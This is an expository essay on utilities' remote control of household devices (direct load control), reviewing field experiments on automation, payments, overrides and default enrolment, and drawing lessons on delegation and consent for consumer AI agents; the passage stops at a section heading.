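# Consent, override and trust when automated agents act on people's behalf: the record of utility device control and its bearing on consumer AI agents

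## How utilities control household devices from a distance

In direct load control, an electricity company or its contractor remotely adjusts a device in a customer's home. The device is most often an air conditioner, a water heater or a thermostat, though lately it may also be a car charger or a battery. The household agrees in advance, usually for a small payment, and the company turns the device down or off for a few hours on a handful of days a year. American utilities have done this since the 1950s, so the practice provides one of the longest records of how people behave after letting an automated system act in their homes.

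Direct load control is one form of demand response, which is any scheme that gets customers to use less electricity, or use it at another time, when the grid is strained or power is expensive. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), in its *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), includes both incentive payments and prices that vary with time, so a tariff that charges more at six in the evening is also demand response. Such a tariff works only if someone in the household turns something off, whereas direct load control requires no action from them.

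### Why a few hours cost so much

Generators have to produce electricity at almost the moment people use it, so a power system needs enough power plants and lines for its busiest hour, and much of that equipment stands idle for the rest of the year. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Electricity* (2024), counted 999 "peaker" plants in the United States in 2021, defined as fossil-fuelled plants that produced 15% or less of their output at full capacity all year. They made up 19% of the country's generating capacity and supplied 3.1% of its electricity. The rest of the grid follows a similar but looser pattern. Ambort and Farrell (2020), in *Demand Response 2020 Edition*, attribute about a tenth of national infrastructure investment to peaks that occur in 1% of hours.

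Wholesale prices follow the same pattern. On 1 July 2026 the spot price in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, rose from $40 to $600 per megawatt-hour as the day got hotter, according to *Leveraging Demand-side Solutions to Meet Peak Demand*, a paper by Advanced Energy United, an industry association with an interest in the subject. Most households pay a flat rate, as the consultancy Brattle Group points out in *Fostering Economic Demand Response in the Midwest ISO*, so they have no reason to use less when power is expensive.

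Utilities can get around the flat rate by paying households for permission to adjust their air conditioners. The reduction per home is small but adds up quickly. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty's 2026 evaluation of a Sacramento programme, gives the example of a central air conditioner that might draw 3 kilowatts. Cutting that by a third in 10,000 homes would reduce demand by 10 megawatts, about the capacity of the smallest plants in GAO's count.

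### From ripple signals to thermostats

Rural electric cooperatives in the United States began fitting remote switches to water heaters in the early 1950s. They used ripple control, in which the utility sends a signal along the power cables and a receiver disconnects the heater. Water heaters suit this well because a full tank stays hot for hours, and a household that isn't running a bath may not notice. Kaiser, Valverde and Hug (2026) explain in *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* that the blocked devices tend to come back on together afterwards, which can create a new peak in demand.

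Utilities next turned to radio. In 1981 the United Power Association, a Minnesota cooperative, installed a one-way radio system covering 95% of its territory. According to EcoMotion's profile of the programme, a master controller determined when transmitters sent "off" commands to receivers in customers' homes. EcoMotion also records that by the winter of 1992–93 Buckeye Power in Ohio controlled 81,000 water heaters, saving an estimated 1 kilowatt each, and that interruptions had averaged 1.6 hours over the programme's life.

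From the 1970s, utilities also put such switches on air conditioners. The usual method was cycling, in which the switch holds the compressor off for a set share of its running time, commonly 50%, 75% or 100%. Air conditioners are a harder case than water heaters because people feel the result. *Temperature Changes in Residential Dwellings from Direct Control Actions* (1996) reports on a Consumers Power Company pilot of 1993–95 that recorded half-hourly indoor temperatures in 200 homes, partly to find out how aware customers were of the control. The utility could not have learned this from its own equipment, because its one-way radio could send commands but not receive anything back.

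Communicating thermostats shifted some of the expense to households and gave them more control. Liddell and colleagues date the "smart" thermostat to the mid-2000s, while the manufacturer ecobee claims to have made the world's first in 2009. Under a switch programme, the utility had to buy each device and pay for its installation, but many households now bought the thermostat themselves and connected it to the internet. The utility could raise the temperature setting by a few degrees instead of cutting off the compressor, and the customer could change it back. Liddell and colleagues see this override as both good and bad for the utility, with the drawback that it makes the size of the reduction uncertain.

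The newest programmes control car chargers and home batteries, which requires some information about the owner's plans. In the Swiss pilot that Kaiser and colleagues describe, the utility controlled 33 heat pumps and water heaters in 22 houses, along with a few cars. Drivers entered when they planned to leave and how much charge they wanted by then. Charging started as soon as the car was plugged in, and the controller could interrupt it only once the battery had reached a minimum level. The designers added this rule to limit annoyance if communications failed. For heat pumps, they capped the length of each interruption and the total blocked time in any 24 hours. Such limits are written into the software, so they apply whether or not the customer is paying attention.

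### One event, step by step

An event is a period, usually a few hours long, when the utility adjusts enrolled devices. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility in California, may call up to fifteen events between June and September, each lasting at most four hours. Suppose SMUD calls one from 4 to 7 p.m. on a hot day.

1. **Notice.** A message appears on the thermostat and in its phone app. Some utilities add an email.
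2. **Precooling.** Before four o'clock the thermostat runs the air conditioner more than usual, so that the house starts the event cool. This uses extra electricity.
3. **Raised setpoint.** At four the setpoint, the temperature the thermostat is told to maintain, goes up. The house is now cooler than the new setpoint and the compressor stops.
4. **Drift.** Heat comes in through the walls and windows. When the room reaches the higher setpoint the compressor starts again, though it uses less power than it would to hold the old temperature.
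5. **Possible override.** Anyone at home who is too hot can turn the setting back. The air conditioner then works harder than normal until the room has cooled to its original temperature.
6. **Snapback.** At seven the old setpoint returns and the air conditioners in all the participating homes run hard to catch up.

The saving shrinks as the event goes on because of steps 4 and 5. In SMUD's four-hour events of 2024, homes that all started at the same time cut their use by an average of 1.32 kilowatts in the best hour and 0.34 in the worst. SMUD tried to even out the saving by starting different homes at different hours. This raised the saving in the worst hour to 0.48 kilowatts but lowered the average across the event from 0.70 to 0.54. Over the three summers from 2023 to 2025, the average home in the standard programme used 2.29 kilowatts during events, about a quarter less than the 3.03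 that the evaluators estimate it would otherwise have used.

No meter records electricity that a household did not use, so every figure of this kind rests on an estimate of what would have happened without the event. A simple baseline takes the household's use on recent hot days, and it tends to come out too low, because utilities call events on days hotter than any of those. Liddell and colleagues instead matched each participant with a similar household outside the programme and calculated

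curtailment = (t₀ − t₁) − (c₀ − c₁)

where t₀ and t₁ are the participants' use on comparison days and during the event, and c₀ and c₁ are the same quantities for the matched households. To take invented numbers: if participants go from 2.5 kilowatts to 2.3 while their matches climb from 2.5 to 3.0 in the heat, the first bracket is 0.2, the second is −0.5, and the event saved 0.7. The simple baseline would have shown 0.2.

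### Who takes part, and who pays

There can be up to three companies between the utility and the household. In Sacramento, the utility decides to hold an event, and a contractor, known in the industry as an implementer, manages the customer list and sends out the call. The manufacturer of the thermostat then adjusts it, and each manufacturer has its own algorithm for trading comfort against savings. Two neighbours in the same programme may therefore have their thermostats adjusted differently if they own different brands.

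Elsewhere, an aggregator replaces or supplements the implementer. It controls many households' devices together and sells the combined reduction to a utility or into a wholesale market. The industry calls this a virtual power plant, which Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) define as an aggregation of resources such as solar panels with batteries, smart thermostats and electric vehicles. The Texas Tribune reports that a state pilot in Texas lets such companies supply the grid when its operator signals a need. Renew Home, one of the largest aggregators, renamed itself Everyday Electric in October 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches 'whole-home' virtual power plant*). By its own figures, the company had more than 1.5 million thermostats in its Rush Hour Rewards programme in 2025. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that a utility using Renew Home's portal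 could call on households in another of the company's programmes in as little as five minutes.

Utilities usually pay households for control of their devices. SMUD pays up to $50 for joining and $25 at the end of each summer. Customers can swap the yearly $25 for a tariff that takes 2 cents off each kilowatt-hour for most of the summer and adds 50 cents during events. Battery owners earn more. Bandera Electric, a Texas cooperative, credits customers $40 a month for control of their batteries, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). The payment sometimes goes to someone other than the person who gives up comfort. Portland General Electric in Oregon pays apartment building owners $20 a year for each water heater it controls, E Source notes, but the heaters serve the tenants.

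A utility's financial return from controlling devices depends on how reliable the reduction in demand is. The Sacramento evaluation found that each participant cost SMUD money on the items it included (cheaper power purchases, changes in revenue and yearly incentives). The programme saves money only if SMUD can count the reduction towards the reserve capacity it would otherwise have to buy, and the rules give credit only for the lowest reduction in four consecutive hours. A customer who overrides in the fourth hour therefore costs the utility more than the reduction lost in that hour would suggest. Utilities thus have a continuing financial reason to care about overrides, and a temptation to discourage them.

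### How many households

Utilities in the United States reported 10.6 million customer accounts in incentive-based demand response in 2023, the latest year in FERC's 2025 assessment. That total includes factories and shops as well as homes, and it covers arrangements other than device control. If utilities used all the programmes at once at the peak, they could in principle cut demand by 30,542 megawatts, with households supplying 31.7% of the cut. FERC's staff do not check the underlying reports, and a single company can change the totals substantially. One utility in the Mountain states accounted for a fall of about 720,000 customers in a year.

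Estimates of the share of households in device-control programmes differ by a factor of two. Utility Dive reports that a 2025 survey by the market research firm Parks Associates and Resideo Grid Services, which runs such programmes for utilities, put it at 13%. Berelson, Sloan and Smith's 2026 paper, *You, Too, Can Be a Virtual Power Plant!*, gives less than 7%. Two of the three work for a vendor of programmes that need no device control, so a low figure suits their case, but their estimate is closer to what utilities report. Utilities count 10.6 million accounts, equal to about 6% of the 167.2 million electricity meters in FERC's assessment. Survey respondents may be counting schemes that only send them alerts. For thermostats alone, Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled in…* gives about four million households.

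Leaving aside the few hundred customers on the special tariff, Sacramento's programme grew from 5,010 participants in 2022 to 15,534 in 2023, 21,711 in 2024 and 28,306 in 2025, and passed 30,000 early in 2026. Grid operators want more participation. In Texas, ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) lists residential customers among those whose participation the operator intends to promote. During the heat wave of June 2025, PJM used demand response of all kinds to cut its peaks by more than 4,000 megawatts.

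### Where a person can say yes or no

When a household enrols, it gives a standing permission that covers every later event until it withdraws that permission by unenrolling. During an event, it can override the adjustment, which cancels or changes that one adjustment but leaves the permission in place. Some programmes block overrides in a grid emergency, an arrangement known as a lockout.

To enrol, people have to know that a programme exists and guess how a warm house will feel on a future day. To override the utility, they have to be at home, notice the heat and realise that the utility caused it. To leave, they have to remember that they joined. The number of people who leave is also a poor measure of dissatisfaction. In the Parks Associates survey, 12% of households had once been in a programme and no longer were, and the reason they gave most often was that their utility had stopped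 offering it.

A consumer AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a person, such as buying, booking or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Its user faces much the same decisions: whether to give the agent access to an account or a payment card, whether to allow a particular action, and whether to revoke that access. Many agents present the second decision as a confirmation prompt, a request for approval before a particular action. The comparison is useful because utilities have decades of measurements on how people handle such choices, and agents are too new to have a comparable record. It is imperfect because a thermostat event does one thing within known limits and is over by the evening, while an agent's tasks vary from hour to hour and some of them, such as sending a message, cannot be undone.

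## Delegation: what people gain by handing over a decision, and whom the agent serves

A household can turn off its water heater through a phone app, or let the utility turn it off through the same app and switch. In the first case the household is using a tool, because it still makes the decision each time. In the second it has delegated, which means it has given someone else the authority to make certain decisions, within limits, and can take that authority back. If the utility turned the heater off without permission, it would be a controller rather than a tool or a delegate.

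Recent writing on AI systems defines delegation in much the same way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a principal (the person whose authority is at stake) who transfers "a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act" and keeps the authority that the mandate records. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegating involves both dividing up a task and settling who is responsible for the outcome.

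*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, which has no limits, from conditional delegation, which applies only in specified circumstances, and temporal delegation, which lasts only for a set time. The standing permission a household gives its utility is usually both conditional and temporal, as with Sacramento's limit of fifteen events a summer.

Under limits like these, a delegate can exceed its authority, as a utility would by calling a sixteenth event, or use its authority badly, as it would by calling a permitted event that left a sick person in a hot bedroom. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats these as separate failures and judges the second by the principal's actual condition, whatever the agent believed at the time. A thermostat reports a room's temperature but not the health of the people in it, so a utility can easily make the second mistake without learning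 of it.

Programmes don't always fit one category. During a lockout the utility has a controller's power for a few hours, although the household can still leave the programme. The Oregon utility that pays landlords for the use of their water heaters is the landlord's delegate, but it is closer to a controller for a tenant whom nobody asked.

### The same switch as a tool and as a delegate

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that separates the effect of having the equipment from the effect of handing over the decision. The researchers worked with a large Canadian utility, which advertised an energy app to its customers and emailed about 306,000 of them. Some 9,020 households joined the app. Of these, 1,661 were eligible for the experiment because they owned a house in or near a large city and had an electric water heater, electric baseboard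 heating or a fast car charger.

The researchers randomly divided the eligible households into five groups and invited three of the groups to join programmes that paid for cutting electricity use during events.

- **Automated.** Electricians fitted controllers to the household's devices. During an event the utility turned down the heating, delayed car charging or switched off the water heater. The household could override all of this beforehand with one button, or override a single device during the event.
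- **App.** Households got the same controllers, but the utility did not operate them. Someone had to turn each device off in the app.
- **Manual.** Households got no controllers and had to turn things off by hand.

All three programmes sent the same notices, 21 hours and two hours before each event, and showed the home's electricity use in real time. The other two groups had no events and served as a comparison.

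The events ran from February 2022 to June 2023. Each lasted three hours on a weekday morning or evening, and a household usually had three a month. The household earned C$1 for using 10% less than its recent average, C$2 for 30% less and C$3 for 50% less. One evening event a month normally paid more, up to C$6.

Utilities normally call events for everyone at once, on days when the weather is already changing how people use electricity. Here each household had its own random schedule. On any given evening some homes had an event while similar homes did not, and each home could also serve as its own comparison on other days. Bailey and colleagues estimated

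ln(cᵢₜ) = βEᵢₜ + αᵢ + τₜ + δXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

with a separate β for each programme. Here c is the electricity that household i used in hour t, and E is 1 during that household's events and 0 otherwise. The term α captures the household's usual level of use, τ captures anything that affected all households in that hour, X is the local weather and ε is what remains unexplained. The percentage change during an event is 100(e^β − 1). For the automated programme β was −0.3047, which gives a fall of 26.3%.

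Consumption fell by 4.8% in the app programme and by 5.3% in the manual programme, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the obstacle had been getting up to turn off the heater, households with several hundred dollars' worth of fittings would presumably have used them, so the obstacle must have been something else.

The app was rather clumsy. Users could schedule their thermostats, but they had to turn off a water heater or car charger themselves before each event, and then remember to turn it back on unless they had set a timer. In morning events, which began at seven, the app households' reduction was only 1.6%, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 7.8% for the manual households. Bailey and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive. An app that let people accept the next day's event with one tap might have done better.

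### Attention, effort and money

Bailey and colleagues also knew which days each household opened the app. On event days when households did not open it, the app and manual households each cut their use by about 2%, compared with 22% for those in the automated programme. On event days when households did open it, the cuts were about 6% for both the app and manual households and 25% for the automated ones.

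Households chose when to open the app, and those who meant to respond had more reason to open it, so the comparison cannot show how much a reminder would help. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the app programme who had opened the app that day, and could have used its off switch, still saved only about a quarter as much as automated households.

A small minority of households made large cuts in their electricity use without automation. Bailey and colleagues ranked the households in all three programmes by how much they cut, and the top quarter included 63% of the automated households, 11% of the app households and 8% of the manual ones. Within that top quarter, the app households had opened the app on 54% of days and the manual households on 60%, compared with 32% for the automated households. Households could make similar savings without delegation, but this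 took a level of interest in electricity that few people have.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2026), in slides also titled *Take the Load Off*, split the reduction into how many households responded reliably and how much those households cut. By a strict statistical test, 77% of automated households responded reliably, compared with 17% in the app programme and 15% in the manual one. The average reductions among these households were much closer, at roughly 32%, 27% and 23% respectively. Most of the benefit of delegation therefore came from getting households to respond at all. The biggest gains were on water heaters, which few people think about from week to week.

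Higher rewards made no measurable difference in any of the three programmes. The reductions in ordinary and high-reward evening events were 25.3% and 27.2% for automated households, 6.0% and 6.5% for app households, and 3.9% and 4.6% for manual ones. This tests the effect of money less strongly than it sounds, because the reward doubled only for households that halved their consumption. It rose by one dollar for a 30% cut and not at all for a 10% cut.

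Other experiments have found that payments change behaviour. *Show Me the Money!*, by the same four economists, found that electric-car owners responded strongly to payments for charging at different times, and went back to their old habits when the payments stopped. Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein (2026), in *Critical Peak Rewards*, studied a British programme in which customers opted in to individual events. Those who opted in cut their use by 23.1%, at an average cost to the system operator of £2,325 per megawatt-hour. The 23.1% figure covers only people who had already decided to take part in an event, whereas the Canadian averages include everyone who ignored the notice. It suggests that people can cut their use a good deal without handing over control, once they have decided to respond.

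The Canadian rewards were small enough that ignoring them was reasonable. A household that always cut its use by between 10% and 30% would have earned C$3 in a typical month, and one that always reached 50%, C$12. Among households surveyed at the end of the experiment, those earning over C$150,000 a year had cut their use by about ten percentage points less than those earning under C$50,000, after allowing for programme and appliances. Bailey and colleagues take this as evidence that people with more valuable time are less willing to spend it on events. It could also mean that such small rewards matter less to people with more money.

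Automated households gained mainly the reward and not having to think about events. They gained little from the electricity they did not use. In the two hours after an event, snapback raised their consumption to about 23% above normal. If their normal use was similar before and after the event ended, this increase cancelled more than half of the saving.

### From participants to everyone invited

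These reductions apply to households that joined. A utility choosing between programmes also needs to know how many people will accept each one, since a programme with a larger reduction per household could save less in total if fewer households join. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the average reduction gives a rough effect per invited household.

| | Automated | App | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
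| Households invited | 423 | 382 | 409 |
| Joined | 177 (42%) | 184 (48%) | 242 (59%) |
| Reduction among those who joined | 26.3% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Rough reduction per invited household | 11% | 2% | 3% |
| Estimate by Bailey and colleagues | 13.7% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

The rough calculation assumes that households that declined did not change their consumption, and that without the events both groups would have used about the same amount. Bailey and colleagues made their own estimate in an appendix by giving the households that had declined an imaginary schedule of events and measuring the average change across everyone invited.

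Their figure for the automated programme is nearly three percentage points higher than the rough estimate. The two would agree only if households that had declined the programme had used almost 5% less electricity during events that existed only in the researchers' data. Chance or a small mismatch between the groups is a more likely explanation for the gap. The app and manual programmes also change order between the two methods, so neither is clearly ahead of the other. The automated programme is well ahead of both under either method.

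Handing over control seems to have deterred few of the people invited. The gap between 42% and 48% is only marginally significant, and both figures exclude households that agreed but never had the equipment installed, some because they never answered the installers and others because their wiring did not meet local codes. These installation problems also help to explain why the manual programme, which needed no electrician, had the highest acceptance.

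But the people invited had already signed up for an energy app, and most customers had not. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, avoided this selection. Working with a public electricity supplier in San Mateo County, California, they randomly assigned 12,174 households known to own an electric car, without first asking who was interested. Several groups received an email offering to manage their car charging through an app. Enrollment was 1.0% among households offered no monthly payment and 4.6% among those offered $40 a month, about 15% of the average electricity bill.

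The Canadian and Californian figures are closer than they look. The 9,020 Canadian households that joined the app equal about 3% of those emailed, so a 42% acceptance rate among them amounts to a little over 1% of those emailed. The comparison is rough, because some households found the app through advertisements and many of those emailed had no suitable device. Still, it suggests that the Canadian acceptance rate applies to people who were already interested, and that utilities should not expect four in ten of their customers to accept.

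### Acting for two parties

Bailey and colleagues describe the automated programme both as the utility managing demand "on the consumer's behalf" and as the household "conceding control to a third party". Both descriptions are fair, which makes it difficult to say whom the programme serves.

When a person delegates a task to an agent whose motives differ from their own, the agent may put its own interests first or withhold information. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Tomašev and colleagues expect it to take a different form as AI agents come to act for several people and organisations at once. Utilities have done this for decades, acting both for a household that wants to be comfortable and for a grid that needs less demand. How badly these aims conflict depends on the arrangement.

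Some households pay more for electricity in the late afternoon, and a thermostat can lower their bills by automatically using less of it then. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with this kind of automation. The household gives up some comfort and keeps the saving. The grid benefits too, but only because the price already reflects what the grid needs.

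In some automated programmes, the utility or an aggregator decides when it wants a household to use less electricity and pays the household for the reduction. The Canadian automated programme worked this way, as do most thermostat programmes in the United States.

**Control imposed as a condition of service.** A utility that supplied electricity only to homes whose devices it could turn off would be a controller, since a household could refuse only by going without power. Paying the household would make this more pleasant but would not amount to permission. Utilities can't impose such control on car charging. Burlig and colleagues point out that a utility can move customers to a new price plan by default, but it usually doesn't know when a car is charging and needs the owner to give it access. Default enrolment in device control, where it is possible, is an awkward middle case because the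 household has neither agreed nor refused.

Managed car charging often combines the first two arrangements. *AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) studied a tariff whose software follows wholesale electricity prices and schedules charging "for the grid and the consumer". The tariff cut household demand in peak hours by 42% and moved all of the displaced demand to cheaper, lower-carbon hours. According to EV Fleet World, the average household saved about £340 a year, and a household switching from a standard flat tariff would save about £650.

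Serving both parties is easy in this case because a car that is plugged in at six in the evening and leaves at eight the next morning has hours to spare. Which of those hours it uses to charge makes no difference to the driver but matters a great deal for the grid. The Californian charging software worked in a similar way, taking account of when the driver needed a full battery, the electricity price, expected output from any solar panels and carbon emissions. Only carbon emissions have no direct bearing on the driver's convenience or bill. Air conditioning on a hot afternoon is far harder to delay, so using it to help the grid reduces the household's comfort more directly.

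### Does a payment put the agent on the household's side?

Utilities can argue that when they pay a household a small amount to control its devices, they are acting on its behalf. They can say that the household knew the terms when it agreed, and that it values the payment more than the comfort it gives up. On this view, an agent acts on a person's behalf if it leaves them better off by their own judgment.

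The Canadian households meet the condition of informed agreement about as well as any. Their invitations described the equipment and the expected rewards, and each notice reminded the automated group that the utility would manage their devices. They also had to agree to an electrician's visit, which is hard to do without thinking about it. A single click during the setup of a new thermostat would be weaker evidence of informed agreement.

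It is harder to establish whether the payment outweighs the discomfort. Automated households overrode the utility on only 4% of the devices connected to an event, but the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever happens if one does nothing, explains this better than contentment does. The app households also mostly did nothing, which for them meant keeping the heating on and losing the reward. If inaction proved that people liked the outcome, the same kind of household would have preferred opposite outcomes depending on which one required a tap.

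Still, if a household noticed an event and let it continue, the event cannot have bothered it much more than opening an app would have. The overrides fit this reading, since 90% of them were on thermostats, where people can feel the effect. For most homes the inconvenience and the payment were probably both small, and we cannot tell from the low override rate which was larger.

In the Californian study, more than 95% of households stayed out of the programme even when offered $40 a month, which makes it harder to believe that a payment is enough for most people. Many may have ignored the email, and some may have objected to sharing data about their car. To separate these reasons from reluctance to give up control, Burlig and colleagues offered another group an app that only monitored charging. Without a payment, managed charging attracted about half as many people as monitoring alone, but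 $5 a month eliminated the difference. The few people willing to use such an app at all therefore needed little payment to accept some outside control.

About a fifth of those who enrolled in managed charging never used it. They could choose unmanaged charging each time they plugged in, and always did, while still collecting any monthly payment, so the supplier paid for enrolment without getting any delegation. Burlig and colleagues also conclude that the benefits to society were probably well below the payments needed to attract people. A utility therefore can't always solve the problem by offering more, because the payment needed to persuade most customers may exceed what their flexibility is worth.

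An agent can leave someone better off without acting on their behalf, and the contrary claim is the weakest part of the argument. The owner of a parking space gains by renting it out, but the driver who rents it uses it for their own purposes. A utility that pays to control a household's devices is in much the same position. It chooses the hours that suit the grid, and the household's interests mainly limit what it may do.

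Robert Metcalfe, one of the economists behind the British charging trial, makes a broader case for mutual benefit in Transport and Energy's *AI managed EV charging could save 650 on bills* (2025), arguing that consumers will pay for a strained grid if nobody manages the extra demand from cars. That is a good reason for a society to want such programmes. But a cheaper grid benefits a neighbour who never enrolled just as much as a participant, so this benefit cannot be what makes the utility the participant's agent.

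How a household is paid matters more than whether it is paid. A payment tied to results gives the utility's decisions some connection to the household's interests, while a flat fee mostly compensates the household for putting up with them. In Canada the reward rose with the size of the cut, so up to a point both the utility and the household gained when the utility turned more things off. Sacramento pays each home $25 a year however much it saves. Once a household has earned that sum, letting the home get another degree warmer benefits only the utility.

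The researchers had drawn the Canadian utility's schedule of events at random, so even with payment by results, the utility was not deciding what would be best for a particular home on a particular evening. The schedule took no account of whether someone was ill or had guests, and a household that wanted to allow for these things had to override the event.

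## Consent: joining, being enrolled and staying in

A household that lets a utility control its heater for ten years has usually made that decision only once, when it signed up, and everything the utility does afterwards depends on it. Ethicists use "consent" to mean permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong someone. Without consent, a utility that switched off someone's air conditioner would be interfering with their home, just as a stranger would be.

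Most thinking about consent comes from medicine and research. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for American research on human subjects, requires that people receive information, understand it and agree voluntarily. For personal data, European data protection law adds that consent must be specific and that people can withdraw it at any time. Each of these requirements is somewhat hard to meet with a standing permission.

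Consent is informed if the person understands what they are agreeing to. A household agrees to events that nobody has scheduled yet, whereas a patient agrees to one operation on a known date. BGE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for customers of a Baltimore utility that cycles air conditioners, set no limit on the hours of control and warn that a summer event could last more than ten hours. A customer can understand what BGE will do, but not how much of it. Sacramento's limits of fifteen events and four hours make consent much better informed, because a customer can picture the worst summer the rules allow. Other people do not realise they are agreeing to control at all, like the Texans who signed up for thermostat control by entering a sweepstake.

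Consent is voluntary if nobody forces or manipulates the person and they can refuse without intolerable consequences. Offering a household $25 a year to take part passes this test because a household that declines is no worse off than before, but threatening to cut off its electricity if it refuses would fail.

Specific consent covers particular actions for particular purposes, but companies can later treat it as covering more. Renew Home, the thermostat aggregator, makes small automatic adjustments called Energy Shifts. Its *All about Energy Shift*, updated in August 2026, tells customers that the standard shifts "can now happen for two reasons". Either the available electricity is less clean, or a utility or grid operator has signalled that the grid is under stress. The word "now" suggests that the list has grown. If so, customers who joined to use cleaner power are now also helping the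 local utility manage grid stress, without having made a new decision.

Consent is revocable if the person can withdraw it. Revocability can partly make up for poor information, because a customer who didn't foresee a stifling bedroom can leave the program after the first event. But they have to know who caused the heat and how to make it stop.

### A randomised trial of the default

How many people agree to something also depends on what happens if they do nothing. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, analysed a large randomised trial of this effect, which the Sacramento utility SMUD ran from 2011 to 2013. The trial concerned price plans and did not involve control of anyone's devices, and SMUD excluded customers who were already in its air-conditioner control programme. The results are therefore good evidence of how strong a default can be,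 but weaker evidence of how people would react to a default that let a utility control their thermostat.

SMUD tested two plans. The critical-peak plan charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve event days each summer, and the time-of-use plan charged 27 cents during the same hours on every working weekday. At all other times, both plans were about a cent cheaper than the standard tariff, which charged roughly 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 700 kilowatt-hours a month and 18 cents after that.

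SMUD invited some randomly chosen households to join a plan, and told others that it would move them to the plan unless they refused. It worked much harder to reach the invited households, sending them two packets in the post, leaving a notice on the door and, in April and May 2012, phoning them. Those it would move by default received one packet and a reminder postcard.

| Share of households on the plan | Invited to join | Enrolled unless they refused |
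|---|---|---|
| Critical-peak plan, June 2012 | 20.1% | 96.0% |
| Critical-peak plan, September 2013 | 18.9% | 89.4% |
| Time-of-use plan, June 2012 | 19.3% | 97.9% |
| Time-of-use plan, September 2013 | 18.1% | 92.6% |

These figures leave out households that moved. SMUD had expected 10–15% of the invited households to join and about half of the default group to stay, and it underestimated both, the second by a lot. The critical-peak plan gives the cleaner comparison, because SMUD told households invited to the time-of-use plan that they might not start until 2014.

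### Joiners, leavers and everyone else

Fowlie and colleagues divide households into active joiners, who enrol whatever the default; active leavers, who stay out whatever the default; and passive consumers, who accept the default. For the critical-peak plan, 20.1% joined when invited, which gives the share of active joiners, and 4.0% refused when enrolled by default, which gives the share of active leavers. The remaining 75.9% are passive.

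The trial shows what share of households belongs to each type, but not which households do. In the default group, active joiners and passive consumers are both on the plan, and their behaviour at enrolment doesn't distinguish them. The shares can be compared across groups because random assignment should give each group the same mix of types. The method also assumes that no household would join if invited but opt out if enrolled by default.

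A similar subtraction shows how much electricity the passive households saved. Let D be the average reduction across everyone in a group, including those who are not on the plan, and let s be the share who are. Active joiners contribute equally to both groups, so they drop out when one average is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference comes from the passive households, and dividing it by their share gives the reduction per passive household:

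r = (D_default − D_invited) / (s_default − s_invited)

During critical-peak events, the default group used 0.305 kilowatt-hours less per hour than households that had received no offer, and the invited group used 0.129 less. With the enrolment shares from June 2012, this gives

r = (0.305 − 0.129) / (0.960 − 0.201) = 0.176 / 0.759 ≈ 0.232

Fowlie and colleagues' regression gives 0.242. The small difference arises because people left the plan during the trial, more of them from the default group, so the average gap in enrolment over the two summers was about 73 percentage points rather than 76. Dividing by 73 gives 0.24.

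Passive households therefore cut their use by about 10% during events, compared with 26% for active joiners. But there were nearly four times as many passive households, so default enrolment saved more than twice as much electricity per household approached as opt-in enrolment. The gap between the two types narrowed in the second summer, when the active joiners' reduction fell from 0.714 to 0.588 kilowatt-hours and the passive households' rose from 0.186 to 0.310.

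The formula depends on active joiners behaving the same way whether they chose the plan or were enrolled by default. People who choose a plan may try harder at it. If so, the formula overstates the savings of active joiners in the default group and understates those of passive households.

### Whether the default left people better off

If people chose plans by weighing costs and benefits, households that stood to save money would have enrolled more often. To test this, Fowlie and colleagues used each household's 2011 meter readings to calculate what it would have paid on the new plan without changing its habits. About half of households would have saved on the critical-peak plan. For 96% of all households, the monthly bill would have risen or fallen by less than $10.

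Expected savings had almost no bearing on who enrolled. Of the households that refused the critical-peak plan when SMUD put them on it, 48% would have saved money by staying, even without changing their electricity use. The effort of switching, which took only a phone call, a text or an email, therefore does not easily explain the default effect. Procrastination does not explain it well either. Invited households had to decide by 1 June 2012, and a deadline should have prompted those with the most to gain to sign up, but the deadline made very little difference.

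The remaining explanation is inattention, which Fowlie and colleagues argue was reasonable. Depending on the assumptions, they estimate that the average household would have gained between $3 and $31 over two years by working out which plan was better, which is too little for many people to spend an evening going through old electricity bills.

Because these sums were small, they conclude that the default made little difference to any one household, and that the difference was probably slightly favourable. Passive households on the critical-peak plan paid about $3 a month less in summer, though this ignores any discomfort or trouble involved in saving. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that extending the plan to all of SMUD's residential customers for ten years would have brought the utility a net benefit of $55.4 million with default enrolment and $8.4 million with invitations.

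A survey at the end of the trial partly supports this view. Fewer than 7% of respondents disagreed that they wanted to stay on their plan, and almost 90% were satisfied with it, compared with 80% of those on the standard tariff. But SMUD surveyed only the households still on the plans, so it missed people who had disliked a plan enough to leave, and only 26% of the default group replied.

*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same paper, also reports that only 60% of respondents in the default group showed that they understood the prices they were paying, compared with about 85% of those who had chosen their plan. People who answer surveys are probably more attentive than those who don't, so understanding in the whole default group may have been lower.

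The trial gives a decent argument that default enrolment doesn't harm people, but it undermines any claim that they consented. If households stayed on the plan because they were not paying attention, staying cannot count as agreement, and it is misleading to say that "over 95% accepted the new plan".

### The case for enrolling people by default, and the case against

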